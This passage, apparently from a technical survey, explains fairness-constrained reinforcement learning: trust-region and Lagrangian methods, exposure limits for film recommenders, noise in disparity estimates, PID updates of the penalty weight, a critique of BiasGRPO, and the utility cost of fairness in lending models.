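J_C is the expected total cost, γ is the discount factor, and A_C measures how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's average action. Suppose γ is 0.9, the current policy's J_C is 4.8 and the limit is 5, so the cost can rise by at most 0.2. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies A_C by 10, so the new policy's average A_C can be at most 0.02.

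This prediction of the new cost uses states that the old policy visits, so it is accurate only if the new policy stays close to the old one, which the second condition, the trust region, ensures. If the cost starts at 5.5 instead, the average A_C has to be −0.05 or lower. The trust region may contain no such policy, and returning to the limit can then take several updates.

A trust region doesn't limit the total distance from π_ref, so a designer who also wants to control that distance has to keep the β-weighted penalty or add a separate limit.

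According to *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO's advantage over dual methods is that it stays within the limits throughout training, while dual methods satisfy them only once the policy has converged. This depends on CPO's approximations being accurate. CPO also has to invert a very large matrix, so the paper builds on FOCOPS, which takes less computation because it needs only gradients, and extends it to several limits. In Yu and colleagues' comparison with POCAR, CPO was often among the fairest methods but tended to earn little reward.

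### Limits on exposure in recommendation

Ge and colleagues applied CPO to film recommendations. Popular films tend to get recommended more, and so become even more popular. The researchers put the 20% of films with the most exposure in one group and the rest in another, and they counted each recommendation of a popular film as a cost. A limit on the ratio of popular to other recommendations then limits popular films' share of all recommendations. For example, a ratio of at most 4 to 1 means a share of at most 80%.

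They tested three limits on two datasets of film ratings. NDCG measures how accurately the system ranks films, and the Gini index measures how unequally it spreads exposure among individual films. These results are for lists of 20.

| Dataset | Limit on popular share | Actual popular share | NDCG | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ratings | 100% | 86% | 9.3% | 97% |
| | 80% | 66% | 7.1% | 95% |
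| | 40% | 37% | 2.9% | 73% |
| 1 million ratings | 100% | 92% | 6.4% | 99% |
| | 80% | 71% | 5.1% | 97% |
| | 40% | 61% | 3.5% | 88% |

The first row for each dataset uses a limit of 100%, which doesn't constrain the recommender. The high accuracy in that row is therefore evidence for the recommender but not for constrained training. The 80% limit reduced accuracy by about a fifth to a quarter, though the system still ranked films slightly better than the strongest conventional recommender in the comparison.

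Popular films' share of recommendations did not match the limits closely. Under the 80% limit, the policy recommended fewer popular films than allowed, perhaps giving up accuracy unnecessarily. On the larger dataset, the policy trained under the 40% limit broke it in testing, giving popular films 61% of recommendations. The Gini index barely moved under the 80% limit. A limit on the groups' shares doesn't stop the system from concentrating exposure on a few films within each group.

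In a longer test of 400 recommendations per user, films changed groups as their exposure changed, and the policy kept learning. The policy gave popular films a smaller share than a conventional re-ranking method did when it updated the groups only every 100 recommendations. *FARE* (2026), a more recent recommender for financial content, includes the target in the policy's inputs. At each step, its PPO version receives the exposure so far, the difference from the target and the time remaining, and adjusts the predicted click rates that determine the ranking.

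### Fairness while the policy is learning

A bank that learns from real applicants may treat many of them unfairly before its policy converges. In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this. They maximise the decision-maker's reward while keeping the gap in expected returns between any two groups within a limit ε. Unlike Wen and colleagues' earlier method, theirs allows decisions to affect groups differently. In their lending simulation, for example, a rejection can lower an applicant's credit score only if the applicant is in the disadvantaged group.

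The algorithm for small problems estimates each group's return from past episodes, with a margin of uncertainty. To check a policy, it compares a high estimate for one group with a low estimate for the other, and then does the reverse. Suppose the limit on the gap is 2, and the estimates are 10 for men and 9 for women, each with a margin of 1. The gap could be as large as 11 − 8 = 3, so the algorithm rejects the policy. Once more data reduces the margins to 0.3, the largest plausible gap is 10.3 − 8.7 = 1.6, and the algorithm can use the policy.

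Among the policies that pass, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's reward, which encourages it to explore. If the estimates are still too poor, it uses a starting policy already known to be fair. Satija and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, no episode breaks the limit. They also prove that the total reward lost compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With four times as many episodes, the total loss roughly doubles, so the average loss per episode roughly halves.

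The guarantee depends on having that starting policy, and its gap must be strictly below ε to leave room for exploration. In lending, approving everyone works as the starting policy if the measure of fairness is how many loans each group gets, but the bank bears the defaults. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that having such a policy is a strong assumption. They also point out that an algorithm with no fair policy to start from and no knowledge of the environment can't avoid risking unfairness in its first episode.

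In the lending simulation, the algorithm had close to zero violations of the limit whether the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants. A comparison method started from the same fair policy but then used its estimates with no margin for error. It lost very little reward but broke the limit many times.

For larger problems, Satija and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each group. They adapted PPO in two ways, with FOCOPS and with a learned penalty weight, and compared both versions with plain PPO over ten random seeds. In one task, simulated running robots had different feet or faced different friction. Plain PPO exceeded the limit of 1,000 on the gap in returns between groups, while both adapted versions stayed within it throughout training.

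In the other task, small and large agents had to navigate a maze, and only the small ones could fit through the shorter route. The initial random policy already favoured the small agents, so the assumption of a fair start failed and every method began above the limit. The fair versions later reduced the gap to the limit of 0.5 and kept it there, partly by delaying the small agents' learning until the large agents could reach the goal reliably. This is levelling down, as Satija and colleagues acknowledge, so replacing a penalty with a limit doesn't prevent it. The formal guarantee doesn't cover these neural-network versions.

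### The case for limits, and some replies

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement because it takes effort to tune, may be unable to reach the solution, and makes the requirement too easy to weaken unnoticed.

They support the claim about reachability with a one-variable problem in which x lies between 0 and π/2, the lost utility is cos(x) and the unfairness is sin(x). If the limit on unfairness is 0.6, the best x gives a loss of 0.8. A weighted sum of the two is always lowest at one end of the range, where either the loss is 0 and the unfairness is 1, or the reverse. No penalty weight therefore gives the solution in between, and dual ascent doesn't settle on it either without an extra damping term.

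This objection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where policies can randomise. Choosing the unfair end 60% of the time and the fair end 40% of the time gives an average unfairness of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half that of the best single choice. Ramirez and colleagues also prove that in convex problems, a penalty with the right weight has the constrained solution among its optima. Their objection applies mainly when the policy can't randomise, or when a neural network can't represent the mixture.

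Their claim about accountability holds in both cases. Someone who lowers λ from 1 to 0.5 appears to be tuning the training, but in the lending example the change lets the gap grow from 0.20 to 0.29. Raising a published limit from 0.20 to 0.29 would be an obvious change to the fairness standard. A team that uses penalties can get much of the same benefit by publishing a target and testing the trained policy against it, because the accountability comes more from the stated number than from the training method.

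Setting a limit is also a value judgement, because mathematics alone can't justify accepting a gap of 0.20 but not 0.21. In *SCALES*, Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022) express a range of fairness principles as limits and use CPO to find policies that meet them. They leave the thresholds to the decision-maker and note that the choice of principle reflects social values. The shadow price can help with this judgement, because it measures how much the objective would worsen if the limit were slightly stricter. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty suits a preference that has no clear threshold.

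Some limits are impossible to meet. *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that must spend a minimum share of their time in each state, such as a server that must regularly clear each client's queue. Its two-state example has only one possible policy, which spends a fixed share of its time in the second state, so no training can meet a higher quota. When a limit is impossible, λ keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a useful warning sign, but a large λ can also make it worthwhile to harm the better-off group, as happened with fixed penalties.

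These limits apply to expected values, so a policy can meet them and still leave one group or the other with nothing in every run, as in the earlier coin flip between two loan applicants. A designer who cares about each run has to limit the expected size of the gap, or the probability of a large one. Meeting a limit on training data also doesn't guarantee meeting it later, as the film recommender's 61% share illustrates, and penalties have the same weakness.

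### What to report

Whichever method they use, developers should publish a frontier with several trained policies, since a single policy doesn't show how much utility would be lost by making it slightly fairer. For each policy, they should report β, λ and the units of utility and unfairness. If they trained with a limit, they should report the limit, the final λ and the disparity they measured on new data.

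They should also report the KL divergence from π_ref that training reached, because β alone doesn't determine it. In the lending example, a gap of 0.20 comes with a utility of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 0.023 at β = 1. At β = 10, the same gap comes with a utility of 0.28 and a KL divergence of 0.006. A reader who sees only the gap and the utility might blame the lower profit on fairness, when the cause is the larger β, which keeps the policy closer to the old scorecard.

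## Stability of training

Even with a suitable λ or limit, training may fail to settle on a fair policy, because it estimates the disparity from a limited number of decisions and the penalty changes whenever the policy does.

### Noise near parity

A penalty on the absolute gap has the same slope at a gap of 0.02 as at a gap of 0.5, so its effect on each update doesn't shrink as the gap closes. If each update moves the gap by 0.03, a gap of 0.02 becomes −0.01, then 0.02 again, and keeps alternating between the two.

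Sampling noise makes training less stable. Suppose a lender approves about half of each group, with a true gap in approval rates of 0.02 in favour of men, and estimates the gap from 50 decisions per group. The standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, five times the true gap. The estimate then has the wrong sign about 42% of the time, counting half of the exact ties, and the penalty pushes towards a larger gap. Pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the average push is only 16% of λ. Reducing the rate of wrong signs to 5% would take about 3,400 decisions per group.

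With a squared penalty, the push has the wrong sign just as often as with an absolute penalty, but its size is proportional to the estimated gap, so most wrong pushes are weak. The two penalties push equally hard at a gap of 0.5. Near parity, the push from the squared penalty has a standard deviation of 0.2λ, compared with almost λ for the absolute penalty. However, the squared penalty's push fades before the gap closes. In the earlier sweep of the lending example, a gap of 0.07 remained even at λ = 4.

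A tolerance band switches the penalty off when the gap is small. Valdrighi and colleagues penalise the advantage only when the estimated disparity exceeds half of their tolerance of 0.05. A band works only if it is wide compared with the noise in the estimated gap. If the true gap is 0.02 and the band extends 0.05 on either side of zero, the estimate falls outside the band 62% of the time with 50 decisions per group, but 3% of the time with 2,000.

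The lender can also average the estimated gap over several batches. Averaging over the last 20 batches reduces the share of estimates with the wrong sign from 42% to 19%, although the older batches come from policies the lender no longer uses.

This arithmetic applies to any absolute-gap penalty, but how much it matters in reinforcement learning has to be inferred. La Malfa and colleagues' erratic results with Fair-PPO aren't conclusive evidence, because the weak link between their penalty and the policy would also explain them.

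### Small groups

Noise also inflates the estimated absolute gap on average, because errors in either direction count as disparity. If the lender approves exactly half of each group, the measured gap averages 0.08 with 50 decisions per group, and about 0.13 with 10 decisions in one group and 1,000 in the other.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity between groups all have this upward bias. For the variance between groups, they give its exact size:

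expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people per group. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.8·0.2/50 = 0.0032, as if accuracy differed between groups with a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the measured variance. Confidence intervals based on resampling the data need a larger correction, because resampling adds more noise. In simulations with equally accurate groups, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 trials, while the fully corrected ones did in over 99%. On US census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in true positive rates between racial and age groups, but the corrected intervals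 included zero.

These tests used trained classifiers, but the same bias can destabilize a learned λ. Suppose the lender limits the absolute gap to 0.05 and measures it on 50 decisions per group. Even if both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, the measured gap averages 0.08, so λ keeps rising. The policy can lower that average to 0.05 only by approving less than about 11% or more than about 89% of both groups, because decisions vary less at those rates. Averaging the signed gap over many batches before taking its absolute value avoids most of this problem.

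Another option is to penalise a gap only when its confidence interval excludes zero. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives such intervals for several fairness measures. With 50 decisions per group, however, a 95% interval extends about 0.20 in each direction, so a real gap of 0.15 would usually go unpenalised.

Stability also depends on the choice of fairness measure. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) reports how gender gaps in an occupation classifier varied with the size of the training sample. With 10,000 or 20,000 examples, the gap in true positive rates for surgeons was usually negative but sometimes positive. At the smallest size, the model predicted only 41 surgeons in the test set. The gap in the rate of positive predictions was more stable, probably because it is calculated over everyone, not only actual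 surgeons. Each sample produced a new classifier, so some of the variation reflects real differences between models.

Giving a small group more weight has a similar drawback, because it makes updates noisier. Suppose a batch of 512 cases includes 5 from a minority, and training gives the minority half of the total weight. If all cases are equally noisy, the update is as noisy as one from about 20 equally weighted cases. With the square-root weights that EQPO uses, it is as noisy as one from about 306. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' report that weights inversely proportional to group size made training unstable.

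Valdrighi and colleagues face the same problem with applicants whom the lender rarely approves. Their method uses similar people who got loans to estimate the repayment of rejected applicants, so one approved applicant may have to represent many rejected ones. If a policy approves a type of applicant 1% of the time, the weight is 0.99/0.01 = 99, leaving out a factor common to the whole group. They replace the 0.01 with the probability that at least one past policy would have approved the applicant. After 50 policies with the same 1% rate, that probability is 39%, and the weight falls to 2.5.

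They also add a term to the loss that penalizes policies that create large weights. In their lending simulation, when the term's coefficient was below 0.1, the weights grew sharply and the difference between the true and estimated disparity ended above 0.01. A coefficient of 0.1 gave the lowest true disparity. At 0.2, the policy approved too many people and had the highest true disparity. These results, averaged over 25 repetitions, are direct evidence that a few heavily weighted cases can distort the estimated disparity in reinforcement learning with a fairness penalty.

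### A reward that changes during training

In the lending example, the squared penalty subtracts less for each approved man as the gap narrows. At λ = 0.5, it subtracts 1.02 when the gap is 0.51 and 0.58 when the gap is 0.29, so approving a man who brings a profit of 1 goes from a net loss of 0.02 to a net gain of 0.42. Advantages that the lender computed earlier in training are therefore out of date.

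A learner that responds fully to an outdated fairness penalty can overshoot even without noise. This is why the earlier iteration for the lender's best policy never converged at β = 1 and λ = 1. The gap started at 0.51 and ended up alternating between 0.98 in favour of men and 0.85 in favour of women. If the lender moves its approval rates only halfway to the new policy each time, the gap goes from 0.51 to 0.08, 0.24, 0.18 and then 0.20, which is close to the solution.

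PPO's clipping and trust regions reduce overshoot by limiting the size of each policy update. A larger KL coefficient β also reduces overshoot, but only by weakening the effect of the fairness penalty. How far the policy shifts in response to the penalty depends on λ/β, where λ is the fairness weight, so raising λ to restore the penalty's effect brings the overshoot back.

A value network that predicts total reward minus λ times total cost adds another delay, because it takes time to adjust when λ changes. If the two totals are 10 and 4, the correct prediction is 8 at λ = 0.5 but 4 at λ = 1.5. An error that is the same for every action only adds noise, as with POCAR's threshold term. But PPO usually computes advantages partly from the predicted values of later states, and errors that differ between those states can make it favour the wrong action.

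In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate networks for reward and cost and combine their predictions using the current λ, so neither network predicts a quantity that includes λ. The five value networks of Xu and colleagues have the same advantage. Fair-PPO's penalty, by contrast, can change when its value networks do, even if the agents behave exactly as before.

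Stooke and colleagues also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause huge updates. At λ = 9, the reward then has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9. A designer who adds a KL penalty has to divide its coefficient β by 1 + λ too. Otherwise the KL term becomes ten times as strong relative to the reward.

One method for handling different units rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In the reported tests, multiplying rewards by 0.1 or 10 hardly changed training. The method needs more care with fairness terms, because a squared gap has a small gradient near parity. Rescaling would enlarge that gradient to match the reward gradient, so the squared penalty would push as hard as an absolute one even near parity.

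### Why a learned λ oscillates

Under dual ascent, λ reflects all past violations, so it keeps rising until the policy gets back to the limit, and by then it is too high. The policy overshoots, λ starts to fall, and the cycle can repeat. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations persist if λ reacts too slowly, and the policy becomes overly conservative if λ reacts too aggressively.

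As a simplified example of the timing, suppose that the gap would settle at 0.5 − 0.3λ for a fixed λ, so a limit of 0.20 requires λ = 1. Each update moves the gap a fifth of the way to the level set by the current λ, then raises λ by twice the violation, which is the gap minus 0.20. In the last two columns, λ also includes a proportional term equal to four times the current violation.

| Update | Gap, dual ascent | λ, dual ascent | Gap, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
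|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 1.89 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.58 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

With dual ascent, λ is almost twice its correct value when the gap reaches the limit, and the gap then falls to 0.09. The proportional term makes λ rise earlier and fall as soon as the violation shrinks, so the gap drops only slightly below 0.20.

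Stooke and colleagues took this idea from the PID controllers that engineers use in thermostats and motors. With v as the current violation, F(π) − ε, their rule is

λ = max( 0, K_P·v + K_I·(sum of past v) + K_D·(latest increase in F) )

The integral term, with weight K_I, is ordinary dual ascent and removes persistent violations. The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds when unfairness increases, even below the limit, and is zero when unfairness falls.

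In tests on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, dual ascent caused oscillation or overshoot in most tasks. Adding a proportional term to the update of the penalty weight λ damped most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. A large K_I also stopped the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In one of the harder tasks, adding a derivative term eliminated the remaining overshoot.

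Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and ordinary dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a test in which PID control hardly oscillated but produced a policy far from the best. A steady λ therefore does not by itself show that training has found a good policy.

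### Fairness limits and later remedies

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with fairness limits in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*. They trained classifiers on US census data and required equal rates of positive predictions across ten groups defined by race and gender. Without limits, the largest violation was 20%. Ordinary dual ascent and their controller both reduced it to about 1.7%, but the controller did so faster and reached 92.4% accuracy on the training data, compared with 89% for dual ascent. The controller applies the proportional term to a moving average of the violation. Without that average, the term amplified noise and made the weights unstable.

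Sohrabi and colleagues measured violations on the entire training set once per epoch, which removed most of the sampling noise. A lender whose decisions change its future applicants has no fixed dataset to measure on, so the noise could be worse than in this test. The claim that λ oscillates in fair reinforcement learning is therefore mostly inferred from work on safety.

Ordinary momentum speeds up many kinds of training, but it is unsuitable for λ because it raises λ more when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing, the opposite of what the proportional term does.

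Several other remedies make λ respond faster. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses "optimistic" updates, which for λ amount to adding a proportional term with the same weight as the integral term. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty, whose push also grows with the current violation. It uses a network to learn a separate λ for each state, and warns that such a network can wrongly raise λ in safe states that resemble dangerous ones. A lender with a separate λ for each type of applicant could have the same problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead calculates λ by solving a small one-variable problem on a fixed batch of data, and leaves PPO's policy updates unchanged.

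Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID settings rarely transfer between tasks. Their controller estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than λ and compensates. It also tightens the limit gradually, so a lender with a gap of 0.51 and a limit of 0.20 might aim for 0.43 after ten updates and 0.21 after fifty. On standard safety tasks, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. The researchers derive a minimum setting meant to replace trial and error, but it depends on bounds on how quickly the costs can change, which a designer usually doesn't know.

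A changing λ also forces the policy to keep relearning. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the policy switches back and forth as λ rises and falls. Its behaviour meets the limits on average over time, but no single policy from the run is the right one to keep. The proposed solution is to give the policy λ as an input, so that it learns in advance how to act at each value.

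The KL term should also help stabilise training. The regularised method in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* damps oscillation with an entropy bonus and a quadratic penalty on λ. The KL penalty towards π_ref in J plays a similar role to the entropy bonus, although the paper's convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks trained on J.

*ReLOAD* explains that when a policy can never be strictly within its limit, λ can only increase, and the reward has less and less influence on training. A limit of zero on an absolute gap causes this problem rather than oscillation, and it is the worse of the two. A designer who wants parity should therefore allow a small tolerance.

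### BiasGRPO

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) argues that GRPO is more stable than PPO for reducing social bias in language models. The researchers trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, using DPO, PPO and GRPO with four answers per prompt. PPO and GRPO used the same reward model, which scores text from 0 (very biased) to 1 (unbiased). The reward has no separate measure of utility, so the experiment tests ways to optimise a fairness term but doesn't test how to balance fairness against utility.

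The training data consisted of about 21,000 prompts, including both questions about social groups and the beginnings of social media comments. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of the model's continuations. The BBQ score is the share of ambiguous questions that the model answers correctly, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
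|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD, toxicity | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| BBQ, correct | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved toxicity on BOLD and scored best on the three bias benchmarks. But its BBQ score was slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, and the reward model had been trained partly on BBQ sentences. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, GRPO again reduced toxicity the most, but its BBQ score fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, a larger drop than with DPO or PPO.

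As evidence of stability, they report that the standard deviation of the reward averaged 0.067 under GRPO and 0.143 under PPO. The loss of PPO's value network fell only from 0.251 to 0.213. This suggests that the network predicted rewards poorly, which would make PPO's advantages noisy.

The lower standard deviation is much weaker evidence, because GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Four answers that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get the same advantages as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When the scores are close together, small errors in the reward model can determine which answers training favours, so a low standard deviation can occur with a less reliable gradient. The standard deviation also falls if the model starts giving similar answers to every prompt.

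The standard deviations for PPO and GRPO may not be comparable. PPO produces one answer per prompt, so its standard deviation includes differences between prompts. If GRPO's figure measures the spread within each group of four answers, it leaves those differences out. If it measures the spread of group averages, averaging four independent rewards would by itself reduce the standard deviation from 0.143 to 0.072.

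GRPO's results also depended on group size. With two answers per prompt instead of four, its toxicity score on BOLD was 0.0243, only slightly better than PPO's, and its BBQ score was 27.8%, worse than PPO's. With eight answers, the scores improved to 0.0124 and 37.8%. Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to comparing answers within larger groups, but larger groups also provide more scored answers. In the main experiment, GRPO learned from four answers for each one that PPO used, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same number.

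Groups of two also have the same weakness as an absolute-gap penalty, because they keep only the sign of the score difference. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better answer gets the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or 0.8. When the scores are close, noise can easily reverse the sign.

Researchers could test whether GRPO's gradient is steadier by freezing a policy, estimating the gradient many times from fresh sets of answers, and measuring how much the estimates differ. They would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds. The significance tests in *BiasGRPO* compare models on the same prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

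## What fairness costs in utility over time

Even a stable training run leaves open how much utility the fairness term costs. The usual measure is the price of fairness, the share of utility that the fair policy gives up:

price of fairness = 1 − U(fair policy) / U(comparison policy)

A lender that earns 100 without a fairness term and 90 with one loses 10%. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the largest such loss over all possible problems, whereas most experiments report the loss in one problem.

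How much utility is lost to fairness depends heavily on the comparison policy. In the lending example at β = 1 and λ = 1, the fair policy has a utility of 0.32. This is 20% lower than the best policy with the same β and no fairness term, which has a utility of 0.40. A lender that cared only about profit would approve every man and no women, for a utility of 0.50, and the fair policy's utility is 37% lower than that. The old scorecard has a utility of 0.31, which the fair policy improves on by about 2%.

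### Does fairness have to cost utility?

The best policy for utility has, by definition, at least as much utility as any other, so a policy chosen partly for its fairness can at best equal it. This argument that fairness lowers utility applies to a real comparison only if the comparison policy is the best one for utility. Training must have found that policy, and the lender must measure utility over the whole period that matters and on the population it will actually face.

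The KL term alone is enough to make the argument fail for utility, because a policy trained with it maximises U − β·KL instead of U. In the earlier case of a biased scorecard and a reward of 1 for every approval, with β = 1 and no fairness term, the lender approves 86% of the men and 64% of the women, and utility is 0.754. Adding a penalty on the squared gap with λ = 0.5 changes the rates to 83% and 70%, and utility rises to 0.766. The KL term had kept the women's approval rate well below the rate that maximises utility, and the penalty raises it by more than it lowers the men's. U − β·KL still falls, from 0.656 to 0.651, because the policy trained without the penalty already maximised it.

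### Why the first reductions are cheap

Small changes to the policy that maximizes U − β·KL barely reduce that quantity. A small fairness weight λ moves the policy by an amount proportional to λ, and the loss in U − β·KL grows with the square of that amount. The gap between groups usually isn't at its own minimum at the original policy, so it shrinks in proportion to λ. Doubling a small λ therefore roughly doubles the reduction in the gap and quadruples the loss.

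The lending example with a biased reward shows this at β = 1, where the gap without a penalty is 0.511.

| λ | Reduction in the gap | Loss in U − β·KL | Loss in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.0029 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.116 | 0.0094 | 0.028 |

When λ rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the reduction in the gap grows by a factor of 1.9 and the loss in U − β·KL by a factor of 3.6. The loss in utility alone also grows by a factor of 1.9, and at λ = 0.05 it is ten times as large as the loss in U − β·KL. Utility is not at its maximum at this policy. The lender would earn more by approving more men, and only the KL term prevents this, so every man it turns away, including the first, reduces its profit. The policy also moves back towards the scorecard, which lowers the KL penalty. This offsets most of the lost profit in U − β·KL but adds nothing to U.

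A lender's utility can also be flat near its maximum without a KL term. If the lender ranks applicants by score and approves everyone above its break-even point, the last person it approves brings in almost no profit, so lending to slightly riskier applicants costs very little at first.

Ge and colleagues' film recommender fits this pattern. On their larger dataset, the 80% limit cut popular films' share of recommendations by 21 percentage points and lowered ranking accuracy by about 0.06 points for each percentage point cut. The 40% limit cut the share by another 10 points and lowered accuracy by about 0.16 points for each. On the smaller dataset, the accuracy loss per percentage point rose from 0.11 to 0.14.

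### When training has not found the best policy

In some experiments, training with a fairness term produced higher utility than training without one. POCAR's lender earned more than one trained with plain PPO, and EQPO made medical models more accurate than GRPO did. If utility is the same quantity in both runs, the ordinary training had not found the best policy. A fairness term can help by shifting training toward cases it had neglected, but better tuning of the ordinary method might have produced the same gain.

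Fairness can also delay learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, require that a learner never give a worse action a higher probability than a better one, even early in training. They judge actions by Q*, the expected return if the learner takes the action and then behaves optimally. For any two actions a and b in a state s,

if Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b), then the learner's probability of a must be at least its probability of b

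and this has to hold in every round, for any environment, with high probability. The definition doesn't mention groups. A firm can satisfy it by hiring from one group whenever that group is better and tossing a coin when the other group is better.

An optimal policy can satisfy the fairness rule, so the loss in utility comes during learning. A learner that doesn't yet know which action is better has to give all the actions the same probability.

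Jabbari and colleagues show how long this can take with a chain of n states. In each state, one action moves the learner a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is 0.5 in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1. Until the learner reaches the last state, its data can't show whether moving right is better than going back, so the fairness rule makes it choose between the two with equal probability. It reaches the end only after n − 1 moves to the right in a row. With 30 states, this takes about 1.07 billion steps on average, whereas a learner without the rule can get there in 29. With k actions per state, the number of steps grows like kⁿ.

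One relaxation of the rule lets the learner give a worse action slightly more probability than a better one, up to a small margin α. With k actions and n states, the time needed still grows exponentially, at least as fast as (k/(1+kα))ⁿ, which is about 1.67ⁿ for two actions and α = 0.1. Another relaxation lets the learner favour an action freely as long as its long-term return is at most α below the alternative's. The algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of states.

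Even Fair-E³ needs a number of steps that grows like k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. Some exponential growth of this kind is provably unavoidable. With two actions, this factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 but about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. The relaxation is therefore useful only when the distant future counts for little, which is a serious limitation for long-term fairness.

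These are worst-case results for a strict rule about individual actions. They don't show that limits on group disparity make learning as difficult. Satija and colleagues' algorithm stayed within a group limit throughout training with a much smaller loss, although it had to start from a fair policy.

Ghalme and colleagues, who require a minimum share of time, or quota, in each state, also found a milder effect. Their guarantee requires (1+d)² times as many samples as the best known result without quotas, where d = n/(1−nρ), n is the number of states and ρ is the largest quota. In their three-state test with a highest quota of 25%, this factor is 169. It is 16 even when all quotas are zero, so part of it comes from the method of proof, not from fairness.

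### Short-term losses and long-term gains

Suppose a loan to a new borrower loses the bank 10 in the first year, but the borrower's improved record makes later loans earn 3 a year. After four years the bank has lost 1 in total, and after five it has gained 2. If the bank discounts each year by a factor of 0.9, the later profits are worth 27 today, so the loan is a good investment. At 0.7 they are worth only 7, so they never make up for the initial loss.

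A bank that maximises profit over the whole period makes this loan without any fairness term, as long as it doesn't discount future profit too heavily. The fairness term raises profit only if the bank would otherwise have planned over too short a horizon.

Jabbari and Wang study how much utility is lost to fairness in a lending model based on the one by Liu and colleagues. They call a policy fair if the two groups' average credit scores afterwards differ by at most α. They prove that, over a single round, the price of fairness can approach 100% as α approaches zero, even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical.

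The price can get this high if, for example, men and women start with the same average score but all the good risks are men. Lending to all these good risks would raise the men's average by 5 points. If α is 0.1 and the bank refuses loans that would lose money and lower the borrower's score, it can make only about 2% of its profitable loans, so the price is about 98%.

Over many rounds, the bank can afford to make loans that lose money now but are likely to raise the borrowers' scores. Jabbari and Wang prove that under certain assumptions, most of these borrowers eventually reach the maximum score. The early losses are then negligible compared with the later profits, and the price of fairness is close to zero.

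The assumptions are demanding. One version of the theorem requires that the people worth investing in almost always repay. If they defaulted 1% of the time, lending to them would lose money on average only if a default cost more than 99 times what a repayment earned. Another version assumes that a loan raises the recipient's expected score, whatever their current score.

The long-run theorems also allow a larger gap than the single-round result. In one of them, the permitted gap α must be at least the average score of the people to whom the bank never lends. If those people average 20 on a scale of 100, the permitted gap is at least 20 points. Because the two results use different fairness standards, they don't show the utility loss under a single standard falling from 100% to zero.

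In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, a policy that maximised growth in scores reduced the gap and had a higher total utility than one that maximised immediate profit and two that limited the gap at every round. The growth policy had no fairness term, so its success is evidence for planning ahead, not for adding a penalty.

### Learning without a model of the population

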